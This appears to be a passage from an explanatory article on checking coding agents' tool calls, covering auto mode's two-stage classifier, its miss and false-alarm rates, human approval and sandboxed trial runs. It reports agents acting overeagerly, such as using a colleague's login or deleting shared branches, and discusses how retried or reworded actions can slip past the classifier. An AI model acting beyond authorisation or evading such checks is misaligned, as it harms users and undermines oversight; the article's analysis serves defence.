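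The budget covers a single run, so the risk adds up over many runs. If 1,000 vehicles each make one run a day with a budget of one in a million, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year could be as high as 31 per cent.

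## Two-stage checks on the tool calls of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a user's instructions. Each request it makes to read or edit a file or run a command is a *tool call*. Several companies now check some of these calls before the computer executes them. The best-documented system, *auto mode* in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses a cascade.

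A vehicle needs an action in every control period, but a coding agent can usually wait. Its files stay where they are while a check runs, and the fallback is not to run the command, although an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The time budget depends on the user's patience and on how much computation somebody will pay for. If each check takes three seconds and a task needs 100 commands, the user waits five minutes longer.

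### What the user authorised

With an accurate enough physical model, a safety check could determine whether a vehicle's action leads to a crash. For a coding agent, even a perfect prediction of a command's effects may not be enough to decide whether to allow it, because one user may have asked for those effects and another may not have.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

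Anthropic calls such actions *overeager*. The agent is trying to do the user's task but goes beyond what the user would approve. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured how often this happens. Lim and Neo cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another language model play the user from there. The simulated user steered each session into three test situations, with three different models as the agent.

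The models' average overeagerness scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest score. But the behaviour that each situation was designed to test appeared in 1 to 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the situation and the model. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models misused the colleague's login in 1 to 6 per cent of sessions. The share of unsafe proposals can therefore vary widely from task to task.

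Auto mode's instructions set a strict standard for authorisation. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act. In Lim and Neo's tests, some agents changed things when the user had only asked questions, which suggests why the rule about questions matters.

When one agent delegates part of its work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over.

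### How auto mode decides

Claude Code divides tool calls into three groups:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. This is a language model with written instructions about what to block.

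The classifier first outputs yes or no as a single *token*, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. It is instructed to block if in doubt. In this cascade, only flagged calls go to a second stage, where the same model processes the same input again and writes out its reasoning before giving its decision.

The two stages' inputs differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation the first did in reading the input. If a reasoned decision takes ten times as long as a one-token decision, and the first stage flags 8.5 per cent of calls, checking a call takes on average 1.85 times as long as the first stage alone, compared with ten times if the classifier reasoned about every call.

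The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. In its tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

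If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

Some protections don't depend on the classifier's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid a call or require the user's approval apply before the classifier runs. Anthropic's *permission modes* distinguishes the decision whether to ask the user from the *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a running command can reach. The sandbox is the closest here to a sound check. If it works as intended, a command without network access can't send data to another computer, even if the classifier allowed the command. But the sandbox can't determine whether the user wanted the agent to delete a file that the agent can reach.

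### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls. The first came from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had denied or that somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send confidential data elsewhere. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

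| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages | Second stage's errors on the calls it received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 11% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The second stage corrects about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms. But it also clears about 11 per cent of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged, since

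(17 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6) = 11 per cent.

Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful the dangerous actions are. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage reduces the expected loss only when a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times.

The miss rates for overeager actions are very uncertain because the sample has only 52 actions. The 17 per cent rate corresponds to nine misses, so the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 11 per cent figure rests on five or six actions, so its true value could be about 5 to 24 per cent. The first stage's rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses, since 6.6 per cent of 52 is 3.4. It could be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated the figure.

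The true rates may also be higher than the estimates, because Anthropic used the same set of overeager actions to adjust the first stage and to compare different kinds of input. The set also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

Even when the false-alarm rate is low, many of the blocked calls can be safe. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 0.4 per cent, the classifier would block about 8 dangerous calls and 40 safe ones in every 10,000. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic cites a company where about 10 per cent of sessions include a block as evidence that the classifier is useful. At the same false-alarm rate, false alarms alone would produce that figure if a session had about 26 checked calls.

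### Retries after a denial

If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Most false alarms cause little disruption, because the agent can retry and usually find another way to do the task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session would reach twenty false alarms after about 5,000 checked safe calls, on average.

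But retries also give a dangerous action more than one chance. If every attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed

1 − 0.83³ = 43 per cent

of the time. For twenty attempts, the figure would be 98 per cent.

Real attempts are probably not independent, because the classifier judges each one against the same user messages. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier is likely to interpret such a message the same way on every attempt, whether that leads it to allow the action or block it.

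If the agent repeats the same action, and each action has a fixed chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is between 17 and 43 per cent. It would be 17 per cent in the extreme case where 17 per cent of dangerous actions always get through and the rest never do, because repeating an action would then make no difference.

Some verdicts change from one run to the next. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar classifier in the code editor Cursor. They ran the same cases repeatedly to find unstable verdicts, such as an action that the classifier allowed six times and blocked four. An agent that tried such an action three times would have a 94 per cent chance of being allowed at least once. They regard instability as a sign that the classifier's instructions are too vague, and they revise the instructions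 to reduce it.

An agent also learns from a denial. Its next attempt may be safer, as Anthropic intends, or it may be just as dangerous but harder for the classifier to recognise, in which case its chance of success could exceed 43 per cent.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports a run in which a different gate denied one agent's attempt seven times. This is only weak evidence that a gate tends to repeat its verdict on retries, because a gate that independently missed each attempt 17 per cent of the time would still deny seven in a row 27 per cent of the time. Measuring the effect would require miss rates for second and third attempts, which Anthropic's published results do not include.

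### The comparison with human approval

Before auto mode, users had to approve most commands themselves or turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the prompts. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To measure how often people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the software replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

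The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer working on a company's live database might read the prompts more carefully. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving. This may be why auto mode missed 11 per cent of the commands here and 17 per cent of the overeager actions. Anthropic, which sells the product, wrote the report, and the report gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode in this study.

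Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, auto mode would look safer than it was.

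Anthropic also gave Apollo Research, an AI safety company, two weeks to look for weaknesses in the classifier using synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo repeated the test, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that this is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

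Auto mode began as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions run by scripts, and those configured for the American health-privacy law HIPAA, still started with manual approval.

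Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier post, it describes auto mode as clearly better than running without any checks but arguably worse than having a person read every prompt carefully.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote to leave some doubt about what the user had authorised. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also lists other people's jobs with similar names. The requests covered jobs, code branches, stored files and running services. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent could change.

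The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Project edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The classifier blocked 30 per cent of the unsafe commands it checked and 32 per cent of the safe ones, so overall its verdicts did not help distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. Results differed between tasks. For cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and 6 of 57 safe ones. For restarting services, it blocked 13 of 40 safe actions, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each denial counted as another false alarm.

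Auto mode was stricter when the request involved live systems, where a mistake would do more harm. The miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent. Both changes are expected when a check becomes more cautious without getting better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

This may be partly because the classifier doesn't see tool results. It may need the list of jobs, for example, to tell whether a job belongs to the user. A separate problem is that edits go unchecked. Version control makes it easy to undo a change to a program, but some of the test projects also contained records of jobs and stored files, so an edit could do the same damage as a command.

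These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests where the authorised and unauthorised items were hard to tell apart. They tested one model in simulated systems in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Another language model labelled each action safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

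Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks. With only one run per request, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

### Reading the files or running the command first

The classifier in Cursor can gather more evidence before it decides. The safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script contains, so the classifier can open the script and search the project's other files. OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions that would go beyond the sandbox of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a safer default for coding agents. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives tool results. It can also make further read-only checks, though it rarely does.

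Opening files takes time, and Gomes and McPeak wanted a small, fast model. They expected models that reasoned less to be faster, but a model that had difficulty interpreting its instructions or the tool call sometimes used more time and tokens and still gave a worse answer. They therefore chose a small model with enough reasoning to reach a decision directly. Anthropic's first stage avoids the extra time and tokens by limiting the answer to one token, which leaves no room for reasoning.

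Gomes and McPeak tested their classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from their colleagues' work and on artificial examples of rarer dangers. In use, it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of conversations include at least one interruption for the user. They don't report miss or false-alarm rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the classifier is right.

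A computer can also do something that is impossible on a road, which is to carry out the action, look at the result and undo it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a check called Caper that works this way:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network turned off, and holds back the output.
3. It summarises what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read any passwords.
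4. A language model compares the summary with the user's request. If it approves, the new state becomes permanent. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a command that removes old build files and recompiles the program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the build instructions make it delete the source code and its history. A check that considers only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

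The comparison between Caper and auto mode used two sets of tasks. The first had 682 tasks in which the obvious way of doing what the user asked could cause harm. The second had 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged files, each paired with a safe version. To make the comparison fair, Caper ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and judge model as auto mode.

| Check inside Claude Code | Harm, first set | Harm, second set | Safe versions blocked |
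|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Neither the agent nor the judge was an Anthropic model, so the auto-mode figures describe auto mode's design with another company's model, not the product customers use. The second set also contained only cases where the command didn't reveal the harm, which are the cases where Caper has the greatest advantage.

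Wu and colleagues also tested Caper outside Claude Code, and compared running a command with predicting its effects. The judge received either a summary of what happened or a language model's prediction based on the command and the files it referred to. The main benefit of running the command was fewer false alarms. With predictions, harm occurred in 3.9 per cent of the second set's dangerous tasks, but the judge blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe versions. With observed effects, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and the judge blocked only 1.0 per cent of the safe versions.

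Gathering and using the extra evidence added little time. The judge took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide with the summary and 3.3 without it. The 95th percentile was 6.4 seconds with the summary and 11.4 without it, perhaps because a judge with clear evidence has less to work out. Running the command in isolation added about half a second if the judge approved the command and 1.5 seconds if not. The computing cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

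Caper can undo only what happens inside the saved workspace. It can't take back an email or a change to a remote database, so it must stop such actions from taking effect outside the workspace during the trial run. The judge then has to decide without observing their full effects. Even when the judge observes every effect, it still has to decide whether the user authorised the result.
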